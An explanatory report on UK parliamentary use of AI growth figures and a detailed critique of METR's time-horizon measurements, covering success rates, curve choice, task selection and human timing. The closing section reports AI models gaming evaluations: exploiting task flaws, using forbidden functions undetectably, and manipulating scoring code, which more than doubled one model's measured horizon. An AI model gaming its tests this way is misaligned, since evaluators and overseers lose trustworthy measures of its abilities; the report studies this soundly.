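Baroness Harding had argued earlier that month, and Hunt repeated, that Britain should settle the rules for superintelligence before the technology arrived, as it had for research on human embryos. In the early 1980s the philosopher Mary Warnock led an inquiry into that research, which proposed a 14-day limit when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days. A growth rate would have been most useful for this argument, because how quickly a similar inquiry would have to work depends on how fast AI is improving. Warnock's inquiry took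 two years. Over two years, a seven-month doubling time would multiply task length by 11, and a four-month doubling time by 64.

Hunt quoted AISI's worst case as a reason to stop, while Markham cited its testing as the kind of work to invest in instead of a one-sided moratorium. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replying for the government, said the institute had tested more than 30 models and that working closely with AI companies was "the best way to proceed". She did not commit the government to seeking a moratorium.

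### Mythos in the June debate

On 4 June 2026 Lord Holmes of Richmond asked peers whether there was a case for a single AI bill covering every sector, and answered "Yes" himself. The four-month figure from Kendall and Jarvis and AISI's estimate of 4.7 months for cyber tasks were both public by then, but no peer mentioned either. Westminster Brief, which republishes Hansard, has the full debate.

Several speakers referred instead to Anthropic's Mythos model and drew opposite conclusions from it about regulation. A Labour peer who had joined ControlAI's campaign argued that Mythos had exposed serious risks at the point of development. The peer said that Anthropic had chosen not to release it to the public, but that a company more interested in profit might be less careful, so Britain needed binding rules. An opponent of new regulation said Anthropic's referral of Mythos to AISI for a safety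 evaluation showed that AI companies already had a commercial reason to take safety seriously, and argued that more rules would mainly burden small firms.

Tarassenko used Mythos to argue for a stronger AISI, the only non-American government body with access to the model for safety testing. He wanted the institute to be an independent body in law, so that a future government could not close it overnight. He also cited Anthropic's prediction that AI would probably be able to improve itself by 2028. This was another forecast of a date, and it came from an AI developer, whereas AISI's doubling time came from the institute he wanted to protect.

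### What ministers told Parliament

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. According to the House of Lords Library, the government said in January 2025 that it intended to give AISI a basis in law. By December 2025, Kendall was telling MPs that she was considering "specific areas where we may need to act" rather than one big bill. Members repeatedly asked ministers when the promised legislation would come.

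The earliest of these answers to describe a trend was a written answer, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A member had asked the government to assess how compulsory testing before release would affect the risk to the public. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that AISI already tests models in voluntary collaboration with developers and that its findings show "a clear upward trend" in capabilities. He did not provide the assessment. Lloyd used the strongest wording, in reply to a question about the risks of superintelligence for jobs (Hansard, 26 January 2026).

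| Date | Minister | Wording on the pace of AI | Reply on new law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Narayan | A "clear upward trend" over 18 months, "which we expect to continue" | Testing is voluntary |
| 10 December 2025 | Narayan | No rate or trend | The government does not "speculate on legislation" |
| 8 January 2026 | Leong | The "possibility of rapid AI progress" | One bill to cover everything would be "very difficult" |
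| 26 January 2026 | Lloyd | A "sharp rise" over 18 months, with continued growth "almost certain" | Updates to follow if there is a consultation |
| 29 January 2026 | Lloyd | "We cannot be sure how AI will develop" | "Unable to speculate" |
| 3 February 2026 | Leong | Some experts expect AI to surpass people by 2030 | Will legislate "where necessary" |
| 4 June 2026 | Minister replying to Holmes | Mythos was a "significant step-up" in cyber capabilities | Most AI to be regulated where it is used |

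"Upward trend" and "sharp rise" are vague but consistent with AISI's results. The predictions attached to them are harder to justify. AISI had warned in December against treating its results as a forecast, but a month later Lloyd told peers that continued growth was "almost certain". Three days later, she told them nobody could be sure how AI would develop over the next five, 10 or 20 years. Both statements can be true, since growth may be very likely while its speed and effects remain unknown, but only the second reflects AISI's caution.

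Leong seems to have confused another of AISI's numbers. On 3 February he said that AISI had conducted more than 30 tests "in the last couple of months". He was probably remembering the ministers' repeated statement to Parliament that AISI had tested more than 30 models, which Narayan's written answer made clear covered the two years since November 2023. Leong's version made the institute's work sound much faster than it was.

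When asked about legislation, ministers consistently argued that existing regulators should control most AI at the point of use, because it has so many uses and these regulators know their own sectors. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked on 8 January whether this gave the developers of general AI models "a free pass". Leong replied that the government was still working out at which level to regulate.

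The answers changed little as evidence of rapid progress grew. In March 2026 Narayan wrote that the government was preparing for "the possibility of very rapid progress" (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). On 20 May an MP asked whether voluntary agreements with AI companies were still enough. The minister began by citing the rules that already apply at the point of use and new powers over chatbots (Westminster Brief). In the June debate a Conservative peer asked why the government had dropped its original commitment. The minister explained the current policy by saying that sector regulators understood the risks best, but did not say why the policy had changed.

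In April the government gave businesses a doubling time for cyber tasks to persuade them to act without delay, but it did not give one to the peers who debated legislation in June. Peers could have used the figure to ask why ministers were not acting quickly themselves, though nothing in the debate shows that the minister left it out for that reason. The figure would also not have settled whether one law or many regulators should govern AI.

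## What "capabilities are doubling" leaves out: success rate and unit

In April 2026, British ministers warned businesses that AI capabilities were doubling every four months, but gave no success rate or unit. Omitting the success rate makes today's AI models look more dependable than they are, though it hardly changes how fast they seem to improve. Without a unit, a claim about task length becomes a claim about ability, but a model that can do tasks twice as long is not twice as able.

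### The same models at 50% and 80%

On METR's original task suite, GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 25 minutes.

GPT-5's 50% horizon is 5.5 times its 80% horizon, a gap of about 2.5 doublings. If both horizons grow at the same rate, AI would need that many doublings to succeed 80% of the time on tasks as long as those GPT-5 completed half the time. Counting from GPT-5's release in August 2025, that would take about 17 months (until January 2027) if horizons double every seven months, or about 10 months (until June 2026) if they double every four.

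Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was about halfway there. METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions implies that its 80% horizon was about 1 hour and 10 minutes. This fits the faster rate better, although METR measured Opus 4.6 on the enlarged suite. The model's 50% horizon had reached 12 hours, so the gap between its two horizons was wider than GPT-5's.

| AI model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Delay if doubling takes 7 months | Delay if doubling takes 4 months |
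|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 | 14 months | 8 months |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 | 17 months | 10 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes | 10.3 | 24 months | 13 months |

A model with a 50% success rate can succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across 26 AI models. When a model attempted the same task several times, all the attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases. If attempts were independent and the chance of success depended only on task length, that figure would be about 60%.

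This affects how much a user gains by trying again. If every attempt had an even chance of success, four attempts would produce at least one success 94% of the time and four successes 6% of the time. If tasks instead fall into METR's three groups, and only the group with varying results has an even chance on each attempt, those figures become 65% and 35%. Retrying therefore helps less than the 50% rate suggests. But a company that finds out which tasks a model always completes can rely on it for those, even if its overall success rate at that length is poor.

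### A constant chance of failure

A simple way to convert one success rate into another comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, assumed that an AI agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its success rate then falls as

success rate = 2^(−t/h)

where t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance, because every extra h of task length halves the chance of success. An agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work has one chance in four of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

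Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

t = h × ln(1/p) / ln 2

For a model with a 12-hour horizon at a 50% success rate, the formula gives horizons of about 3.9 hours at 80%, 1 hour 49 minutes at 90%, 10 minutes at 99% and one minute at 99.9%. Ord calculated that with a seven-month doubling time, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. With a four-month doubling time, the gap would be about two years.

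Ord reasoned that a long task is a chain of steps, any one of which can end the attempt, and that AI agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes. The formula fitted METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve did, and it was simpler, with one adjustable number for each model instead of METR's two.

The formula fits later models worse. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, while METR measured 15. For GPT-5, it gives 44 minutes, while METR measured 25. For Opus 4.6, it gives 3.9 hours, more than three times METR's figure of 1 hour and 10 minutes, so anyone who used it to decide which tasks to delegate would have greatly overestimated what the model could do reliably.

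Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting evidence from a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve. This formula has a second number, k, that lets the failure rate change with task length. The failure rate is constant when k is 1 and falls when k is below 1. The fitted k was below 1 for every AI model, and mostly around 0.6.

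With k at 0.6, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds on 86% of one-hour tasks, compared with 94% if the failure rate were constant. On 24-hour tasks it succeeds 35% of the time, compared with 25% at a constant rate. The original constant-rate formula was therefore too optimistic about short tasks and too pessimistic about long ones. For people, k was lower, at about 0.37, so a person would do better than an AI agent with the same 50% horizon on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

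*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's success curves cannot establish that an agent becomes less likely to fail the longer it has been working, because differences between tasks produce the same pattern. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of 16 hours. The agent would succeed on 73% of one-hour tasks, 58% of two-hour tasks and 45% of four-hour tasks. With a single constant failure rate, 73% success at one hour would fall to 53% at two hours and 28% at four. Success falls more slowly in the mixture because, as tasks get longer, a larger share of the successes comes from the group with the 16-hour half-life. The failure rate within each task stays constant. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

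Zhao then tested the idea on METR's repeated attempts by comparing how often one attempt succeeds with how often two attempts at the same task both succeed. For five leading models on the original suite, the results ruled out a failure rate that only falls or stays level during a task, under several assumptions that can't be verified from METR's data. On the enlarged suite, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Failure may become more likely as a task goes on, or human time may be a loose measure of how hard a task is for AI. A manager deciding when to check an agent's work can't tell from a time horizon whether the agent tends to fail early or late.

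### How the choice of curve changes both horizons

A different weakness of METR's logistic curve is its sensitivity to occasional failures on very easy tasks. If the curve predicts 99.9% success on a set of such tasks and the model succeeds on only 90%, the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve to reduce this large error. That lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon, so the gap between them widens.

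Fitting the other reasonable curves in METR's March note lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Errors in the human times probably also make the 80% horizon too low. METR roughly estimates that correcting for them would raise it by about 20%, but could not rule out anything from no change to a 50% increase. METR still considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

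METR normally fits a separate slope for each AI model, but it also tried a single slope for all of them. It tested each method by leaving out a family of similar tasks, fitting the curve to the rest, and predicting the results on the omitted tasks. The single slope predicted best, so it deserves more weight than the other alternatives. For Opus 4.6, METR's results imply single-slope horizons of about 8 hours 20 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 35 minutes at 80%. The ratio between the two horizons falls from 10 to about 5, close to GPT-5's, and the delay at a four-month doubling time falls from 13 months to between nine and 10.

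The disagreement is much larger at high success rates. The table compares four curves for Opus 4.6. METR does not publish 99% horizons, so the last column extends each curve from its other two values.

| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate, starting from 12 hours | 12 hours | 3.9 hours | 10 minutes |
| METR's logistic curve | 12 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes | 20 seconds |
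| Logistic curve with a single slope | 8 hours 20 minutes | 1 hour 35 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Weibull curve | 11 hours 10 minutes | 1 hour 8 minutes | 8 seconds |

The 20-second and 8-second figures show how little information the data provide about very high success rates. They don't measure what Opus 4.6 can do reliably. Ord found an even larger disagreement, with the Weibull curve giving a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic curve's, and called 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

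METR explains that measuring a 99% time horizon would take many more tasks, and that these would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and to time people on. Faulty tasks would also affect the result more. If the scoring were broken on 2% of tasks, even a perfect model could not reach 99%.

The choice of curve matters less for comparing models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's logistic curve and an exponential one like Ord's to mathematical programming problems. AI models ranked in much the same order under both curves and had similar horizons.

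### Why the success rate hardly changes the doubling time

Although 80% horizons are much shorter than 50% horizons, they have grown at almost the same rate. In the revised version of METR's original study, Kwa and colleagues calculated a doubling time of 204 days at 80% and 207 days at 50%, a difference well within the margin of error. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months for cyber tasks at both success rates.

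In METR's formula, the slope alone determines the ratio between the two horizons. If every AI model has the same slope, that ratio stays constant, so both horizons must double in the same number of months. A single slope predicted METR's results best, which is good evidence for equal doubling times. Ord's formula also gives equal doubling times at every success rate, because halving the failure rate doubles every horizon.

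Recent models give some reason to doubt that the 80% horizon is doubling as fast as the 50% horizon. Ord noticed that Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about 2.5-fold and the 80% horizon only about 1.4-fold, according to figures in Lewis (2026), in *General capability*. But this is one pair of models, and later ones may not repeat the pattern. Both were also measured near the limit of METR's suite, where failures on easy tasks distort both horizons. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. That is reasonable, but nobody has measured it.

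The success rate therefore matters mainly to people deciding what to entrust to AI this year, because it can change the answer from a day and a half of work to an hour. The right rate depends on how serious a failure would be. An attacker who can easily try again may care most about the 50% horizon. A hospital or a bank would want a rate closer to 99%, and estimates of one model's horizon at 99% range from seconds to minutes.

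### What doubles is human time

Coast FM turned a result about task length into a claim about ability when it reported that AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months.

METR's formula shows the difference. In a series of AI models with β equal to 1, about the slope of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model with a one-hour horizon has an 11% chance of completing an eight-hour task. Doubling the horizon to two hours raises the chance to 20%, and further doublings raise it to 33%, 50% and 67%. On a one-minute task, the first doubling raises it only from 98.4% to 99.2%. A user with short tasks would hardly notice an improvement described in a headline as twice as good.

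Lewis compared METR's time horizons with the models' raw scores, the share of tasks in the suite that each model completed. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about six percentage points of score, or roughly 14 of the 228 tasks. Progress looks like a straight line that becomes steeper around 2024 when charted as raw scores, but it curves sharply upward when the same results are charted as time horizons on a linear scale.

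The two charts differ because the human time needed for a task rises much faster than its difficulty for AI, and neither chart is wrong. *BRIDGE* (2026) used item-response theory, the statistics behind many school examinations, to estimate the difficulty of METR's tasks based on which AI models solved them. Each step up in difficulty multiplied the human time by about 2.26. This relationship accounted for 81% of the variation, which supports METR's use of human time on a logarithmic scale. It also means that if the length of tasks AI can do doubles at regular intervals, their difficulty rises by an equal step each time.

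### Equal multiples can be unequal steps

The October 2026 reanalysis by Nguyen and Fithian shows that those steps are not all equal. They used METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate each task's difficulty and each model's ability.

The curve is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so how long a task takes people does little to predict whether an AI model will succeed at it. A model's measured task length can therefore rise from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours. A rise from four minutes to 15, nearly two doublings, means little change in the model's chance of success on tasks of any length.

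Their method beat even the single-slope logistic curve at predicting results left out of the fitting, on all 12 accuracy measures they used. Some of their new estimates for models with horizons of two to 15 minutes fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

Despite this result, METR's doubling trend still holds as a steady rise in the models' estimated abilities. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted those abilities, after rescaling, the points almost exactly matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability than of minutes, and a label such as "15 minutes" is less trustworthy for a model in the flat stretch.

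Nobody knows the shape of the curve beyond the 30 hours that the suite covers. Nguyen and Fithian warn that it could become flat or steep again. If it were flat between a week and a month, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow quickly in that range without much gain in ability. If it were steep, progress could appear to stall while models were still improving as fast as before.

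### Whether AI ability has a natural scale

Lewis takes the objection further and argues that no existing measure shows how much better one AI model is than another. Test results can usually rank models, but saying that one is twice as good requires a scale with equal steps and a true zero. Two degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one degree, because zero Celsius is not the absence of heat. Similarly, someone who scores six out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who scores four, but the scores don't show that they are 50% better.

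Time horizons are measured in time, so they have a true zero and it is meaningful to say that one is double another. Lewis objects to treating them as a measure of ability. By METR's corrected figures, the 50% horizon rose from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If ability were proportional to the horizon, that one update would have added more ability than all AI progress up to and including Opus 4.5, which few people who have used both models would accept.

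The example is somewhat unfair because the estimate for Opus 4.6 is so uncertain, and Lewis notes that on the 80% horizon the update added only 40% as much as everything before it. But whenever a quantity more than doubles, the increase is larger than the previous total, and Lewis finds another case between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, where the measurements are better.

Lewis suggests that the exponential growth in task length comes from people as much as from AI. The time people need rises exponentially as a task gets harder for them, so modest differences in skill produce large differences in speed. METR's own engineers completed some tasks from METR's code about 10 times faster than the people it had hired to be timed. Already knowing the code must account for much of that difference, and it would be strange to call the engineers 10 times as able. On this view, steady progress in AI's ability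 would produce exponential growth in task length.

Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score, shows a much straighter line than METR's chart. Lewis thinks the two show the same progress on different scales, and does not think the straighter line is any closer to the truth. An official could describe that progress as either steady or exponential without misstating the data.

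Lewis also questions whether the speed-up around 2024 is real. It occurred around when models had mastered METR's very short tasks and were moving on to its longer software tasks. If the longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, scores on them would rise faster even if ability grew at a constant pace. This may explain part of the speed-up but is unlikely to explain all of it, because AISI found faster progress on cyber tasks with its own suite.

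Task length still matters to employers because they pay for working time. An AI model that can take on a two-day job is more useful to them than one that must stop after a day's work. Lewis accepts that time is what people and AI systems actually spend. The doubling of task length is a real change in how much work people can hand over at once, but it doesn't measure how much more intelligent AI has become.

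An hour of one kind of work also does not equal an hour of another. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons at an 80% success rate with data from OpenAI and Google on their internal work. Horizons extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, which Naam based on Epoch's index. The success rate is the same on both sides, so differences between the tasks are the most likely explanation for the rest.

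## Which tasks were tested and whose working times were used

METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software and research tasks that a program can grade. The internal company work that Naam compared with METR's results is messier. METR based its task lengths mostly on the working times of contractors who had never seen the code before. The choice of tasks limits how far the results apply to other work, and how many hours each model is credited with depends partly on whose working times are used.

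### Work that a program can grade

Kwa and colleagues list five ways in which their tasks differ from most real work:

- A program scores every answer, so a task needs a fixed goal and leaves little room for judgment.
- No task involves cooperating or competing with anyone else.
- Few tasks require the careful use of a limited resource.
- A single mistake rarely ruins an attempt, partly because METR wanted to keep down the cost of timing people.
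- The environment changes very little unless the model changes it.

By contrast, an engineer repairing a bank's live payment system works while customers are using it and colleagues are changing other parts of it, and one wrong command can lose data.

METR also chose tasks that an outsider could finish with little context, by which Kwa and colleagues mean knowledge that experienced employees have but the instructions leave out. For example, someone who maintains a software package may recognize a bug from earlier ones, know where in the code to look, and know whether the organization would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair.

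Such tasks also resemble the exercises that companies use to train models. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the original study, wrote that anything a program can grade can become a training exercise. To avoid overestimating how models perform in ordinary work, METR would have to build more realistic exercises than the AI companies do, which Kwa considers hard. METR also mostly writes tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage within a year or two, and this selection may introduce bias.

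To find out how much these differences matter, Kwa and colleagues scored their HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors. These include the five differences above and whether the situation is new, mistakes are irreversible, it is hard to tell what one's own actions caused, and success is hard to measure. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier tasks of the same length. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that METR should have made this its main result.

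Witkin's figure measures how well models released up to early 2025 performed, not how fast they were improving. Kwa and colleagues found similar trends on the messier and less messy halves of their tasks, and saw no sign that progress on the messier half was levelling off. But a program graded the messier tasks too, so the comparison cannot show whether progress is slower in work that only a person can judge. Kwa and colleagues accept that progress may be meaningfully slower across the full range of tasks in a software engineer's job. The judgment tasks that Kinniment and colleagues reported on in November 2026 begin to address this question, but there are too few of them to estimate a growth rate.

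Kwa and colleagues also read failed attempts to see what went wrong. A late-2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of 31 failed runs, while o1 did so in only two of 32. o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with eight for GPT-4, but the tasks it failed were harder. Models still struggled when they had no clear feedback on their progress or had to seek out information.

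### How horizons vary between fields

The broadest comparison of fields is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, which applied the method to nine existing benchmarks in July 2025. In software, mathematics and science, the best models had 50% horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. Doubling times ranged from about three months in contest mathematics to about 20 months in self-driving.

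| Field | Benchmark | 50% horizon | Doubling time | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and research | METR's own suite | About 100 minutes | About 4 months | People timed on most tasks |
| Contest mathematics | Mock AIME | 50 to 200 minutes | About 3 months | Kwa's estimates from the exam's time limit |
| Operating a computer by sight | OSWorld | 40 to 100 times shorter than in software | Similar to software | Length of demonstrations |
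| Self-driving | Tesla's driving software | Not comparable | About 20 months | Separate method, based on driving time between failures |
| Understanding video | Video-MME | Not meaningful | None | Length of the video |

METR estimated that AI time horizons on computer-use tasks were about two years behind those on software tasks but growing at a similar rate. Inaccurate mouse clicks explained part of the lag, and OSWorld's creators traced 75% of failures to them. These figures are now too old to quote as current. If the two-year lag had continued, the best computer-use horizon would have reached about 40 minutes by late 2026, matching the best software horizon in late 2024.

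In some fields, length barely predicts whether a model will succeed. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos of under two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slow decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which METR does not consider meaningful. Results on SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance programming jobs, are harder for METR to explain. Better-paid jobs should generally take longer, but o1's success rate was not significantly related to the price. The jobs are similar to METR's own tasks, and Kwa wrote in January 2026 that he still did not know why the relationship was missing.

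The data behind the nine-benchmark comparison are also rough. For benchmarks with only a published overall score, METR could not calculate both a horizon and a slope, so it assumed the average slope from its own suite. In a comment at Transformer, Witkin objected that many of the human times were guesses, that the tasks were just as unrealistic as METR's, and that AI companies train their models heavily for all of these tests. On this view, the benchmarks cannot confirm one another because they share the same weaknesses.

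That is a good reason not to count the nine benchmarks as independent confirmations. METR calls any single result noisy and expects every benchmark to be easier than real work in the same field. It also notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that the benchmarks mostly don't test. The comparison does show that fast exponential growth is not limited to METR's own tasks, but it gives little support for applying a single doubling time to all of AI.

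Newer figures come from separate sources and cover different kinds of work. AISI's cyber tasks show fast growth in time horizons for another kind of computer work. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes. Naam reports that the horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than expected from extrapolating METR's results. If that continues, horizons on real research work will differ from those on METR's tasks in growth rate as well as level. But four months is a short period, and Naam compares OpenAI's figures with an extrapolation, not with METR's measurements.

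### The people METR timed

Witkin objects mainly to the human times. HCAST's developers recruited people mostly through the professional contacts of METR's employees, and 140 engineers made 563 attempts at the tasks. For the 97 HCAST tasks in its original study, METR had 286 successful attempts, or about three per task, many of them by the same people. Witkin thinks this group is too small and too closely connected to show how long the work takes "humans", the word METR used in its public summary.

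The count is about right. Excluding tasks that nobody completed, there were between three and four successes per task. In the enlarged suite, according to Nguyen and Fithian, people typically made about four attempts at each task, and METR used experts' estimates for 29% of tasks.

Some of those estimates are plainly wrong. METR's data give 18 hours for the easy version of one of the tasks by the pseudonymous writer abstractapplic, and 10 hours for the hard version. Replying to abstractapplic's *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (2025), Kwa said that METR had made as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable. Good tasks were very expensive, and METR had already spent more than $150,000.

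Witkin also objects to how people were paid. They earned $50 to $100 an hour, so they earned more if they worked more slowly. Those who succeeded received a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the task's average time, and the fastest person received a second bonus calculated at the full hourly rate. On a task averaging two hours, someone earning $80 an hour would get an extra $80 for succeeding and another $160 for being the fastest. They could also earn $160 by working two hours longer, without having to be the fastest.

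Witkin objected that hourly pay gave contractors a reason to work slowly. Kwa and colleagues worried instead that contractors often had an incentive to guess quickly or give up, because they could move on to other tasks. The chance to move on also weakens Witkin's objection, since working slowly delayed the next task and its bonuses. Hourly pay may still have lengthened the recorded times, but neither Witkin nor METR measured by how much.

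Giving up early matters because METR calculates a task's length only from successful attempts. On the longer tasks, people often failed more than half the time, so the recorded lengths may be too short. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon of only about 1.5 hours for the people themselves, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. The researchers consider this figure artificially low because of the pay scheme.

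*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* accounts for human failures by finding the longest task on which a model is at least as reliable as the people METR timed. That length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. Part of the difference comes from the definition, because people's success also falls as tasks get longer. When a model's 50% horizon doubles, the task length at which its success rate falls to the human rate therefore more than doubles. If people gave up on tasks because of how they were paid, models will also seem to match them too soon.

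METR's own checks provide the best evidence that the times are too long. Its staff watched recordings of 50 attempts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR also gave contractors some real problems from its own code and found that the staff who maintained the code were 5 to 18 times faster. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113 minutes, and the contractor's solution still needed changes.

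Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes would be between 18 and 64 minutes if measured in maintainers' time. If horizons double every 4.3 months, AI would need another 10 to 18 months to reach 320 minutes on this stricter measure.

However, when METR tried three AI models on these problems, their results were consistent with predictions from the contractors' times and worse than predictions from the maintainers' times. The test was very small, but it suggests that a newcomer's time is the better guide to what a model can do. Kwa accepts that top engineers would be faster than the people METR timed, but says using the same standard throughout mattered most. The horizons are therefore misleading mainly to readers who have a different worker in mind. The White House chart is labelled in hours of work for a human engineer, which many people would take to mean an engineer doing a familiar job.

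### When a timing error changes the doubling time

People often replied to Witkin that errors in the human times do not affect the trend, because a constant error leaves the doubling time unchanged. One reader of Witkin's essay argued that the exact hours hardly matter as long as growth is exponential.

Witkin answers that the error probably varies with task length. A specialist may save little time on a task that takes anyone a few minutes, but a lot on one that takes a newcomer all day. If METR has overstated the times for long tasks by more than those for short ones, models have improved more slowly than its chart shows.

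The size of the effect depends on how many doublings METR has measured. If it measured D doublings, each taking T months, and overstated its longest tasks by e times as much as its shortest, then

corrected doubling time = T × D / (D − log₂ e)

METR measured about 13.2 doublings in task length from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5. A fivefold difference in the error would remove 2.3 of them and raise the long-run doubling time from 6.5 months to 7.9. METR measured only 6.5 doublings between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Opus 4.5. If the whole fivefold difference fell within this later period, the doubling time for recent models would rise from 4.3 months to 6.7, and most of the apparent acceleration would disappear.

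The reply is therefore much stronger for the seven-month figure than for the four-month one. Kwa makes a similar distinction. METR's tasks vary in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so even an error that depended on length would have little effect on the long-run trend. But his colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no human timings. If the estimates for those tasks were consistently too high or too low, METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. Breeden's claim that growth is accelerating depends on that speedup.

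Inaccurate estimates of working time probably affected METR's results for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects. For models from 2024, horizons on that benchmark doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own suite. The SWE-bench times were estimates of how long the problems would take engineers who had already spent a few hours with the code. They were shorter than contractors' actual times, especially for the easiest problems. Kwa and colleagues think these low estimates made weaker models' horizons too short and growth look too fast.

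Evidence on the direction of the error in METR's own suite is mixed. Reading instructions takes up much of the time on short tasks, so removing it would shorten them most and make growth look faster. The maintainers' advantage was also 16 times on the five-minute repair but just under six times on the 20-minute one, the opposite of the pattern Witkin expects, though two repairs are very weak evidence. METR's check on its researchers' estimates supports Witkin because it suggested that the longest tasks are somewhat shorter than listed.

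Witkin also argued that METR's confidence intervals leave out uncertainty in the human times, and that proper intervals for those times would be enormous. When ErnestScribbler added this uncertainty in the November 2026 reanalysis, the intervals around the models' horizons widened by only 14%, because random errors on individual tasks largely cancel out across the suite. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, or less than two weeks for a doubling time of four months.

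The reported hours were much less certain than the growth trend. If all the human times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, a reported horizon of two hours could be off by a factor of 2.3, so the true figure could be anywhere from 52 minutes to 4.6 hours. This supports Witkin's doubts about the hours, but it does not show that the chart is uninformative about growth.

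ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger workers did the harder tasks. If so, the recorded times for long tasks are shorter than the people who did the easy tasks would have needed. Correcting for this bias would lengthen the newest models' horizons more than the older models' and shorten the doubling time, so progress would be faster than METR reports.

### Successes that would not count at work

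Some of the tasks may have been easier for models than for people because the answers were public and models could have learned them in training. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 groups of similar HCAST tasks in the original study. Of those 35, eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. METR's later check on Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much public tasks can affect a horizon, although METR thought that model's scores looked legitimate.

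*How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks took people between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025, and that their topics were public. A company could therefore also lengthen its models' measured horizons by training them on those topics, even by accident and without seeing any answers. A commenter replied that the conclusion of exponential growth also rests on six years of earlier results and on other datasets. This is a good defense of the long-run trend, but a weaker one of the newest models' results.

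Models also sometimes cheat. In June 2025 METR reported increasingly clear cases of models exploiting flaws in its tasks to seek impossibly high scores. NIST, the US standards institute, explains that reinforcement learning can teach this behavior when exploiting a loophole earns a high reward. One RE-Bench task forbids certain programming functions, but models sometimes used them indirectly in ways the scoring program could not detect. Kwa and colleagues judged that this had not meaningfully affected the original results.

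By 2026, cheating could considerably change a model's measured horizon. gentic.news reports that METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 a horizon of about 5.7 hours when it counted runs that manipulated the scoring code as failures, and about 13 hours when it counted them as successes. The article is second-hand and wrongly describes the horizon as how long a model can operate by itself. If its figures are right, the scoring rule made as much difference as five months of progress at METR's rate for recent models. METR normally counts such runs as failures, but it can do so only when it detects them.

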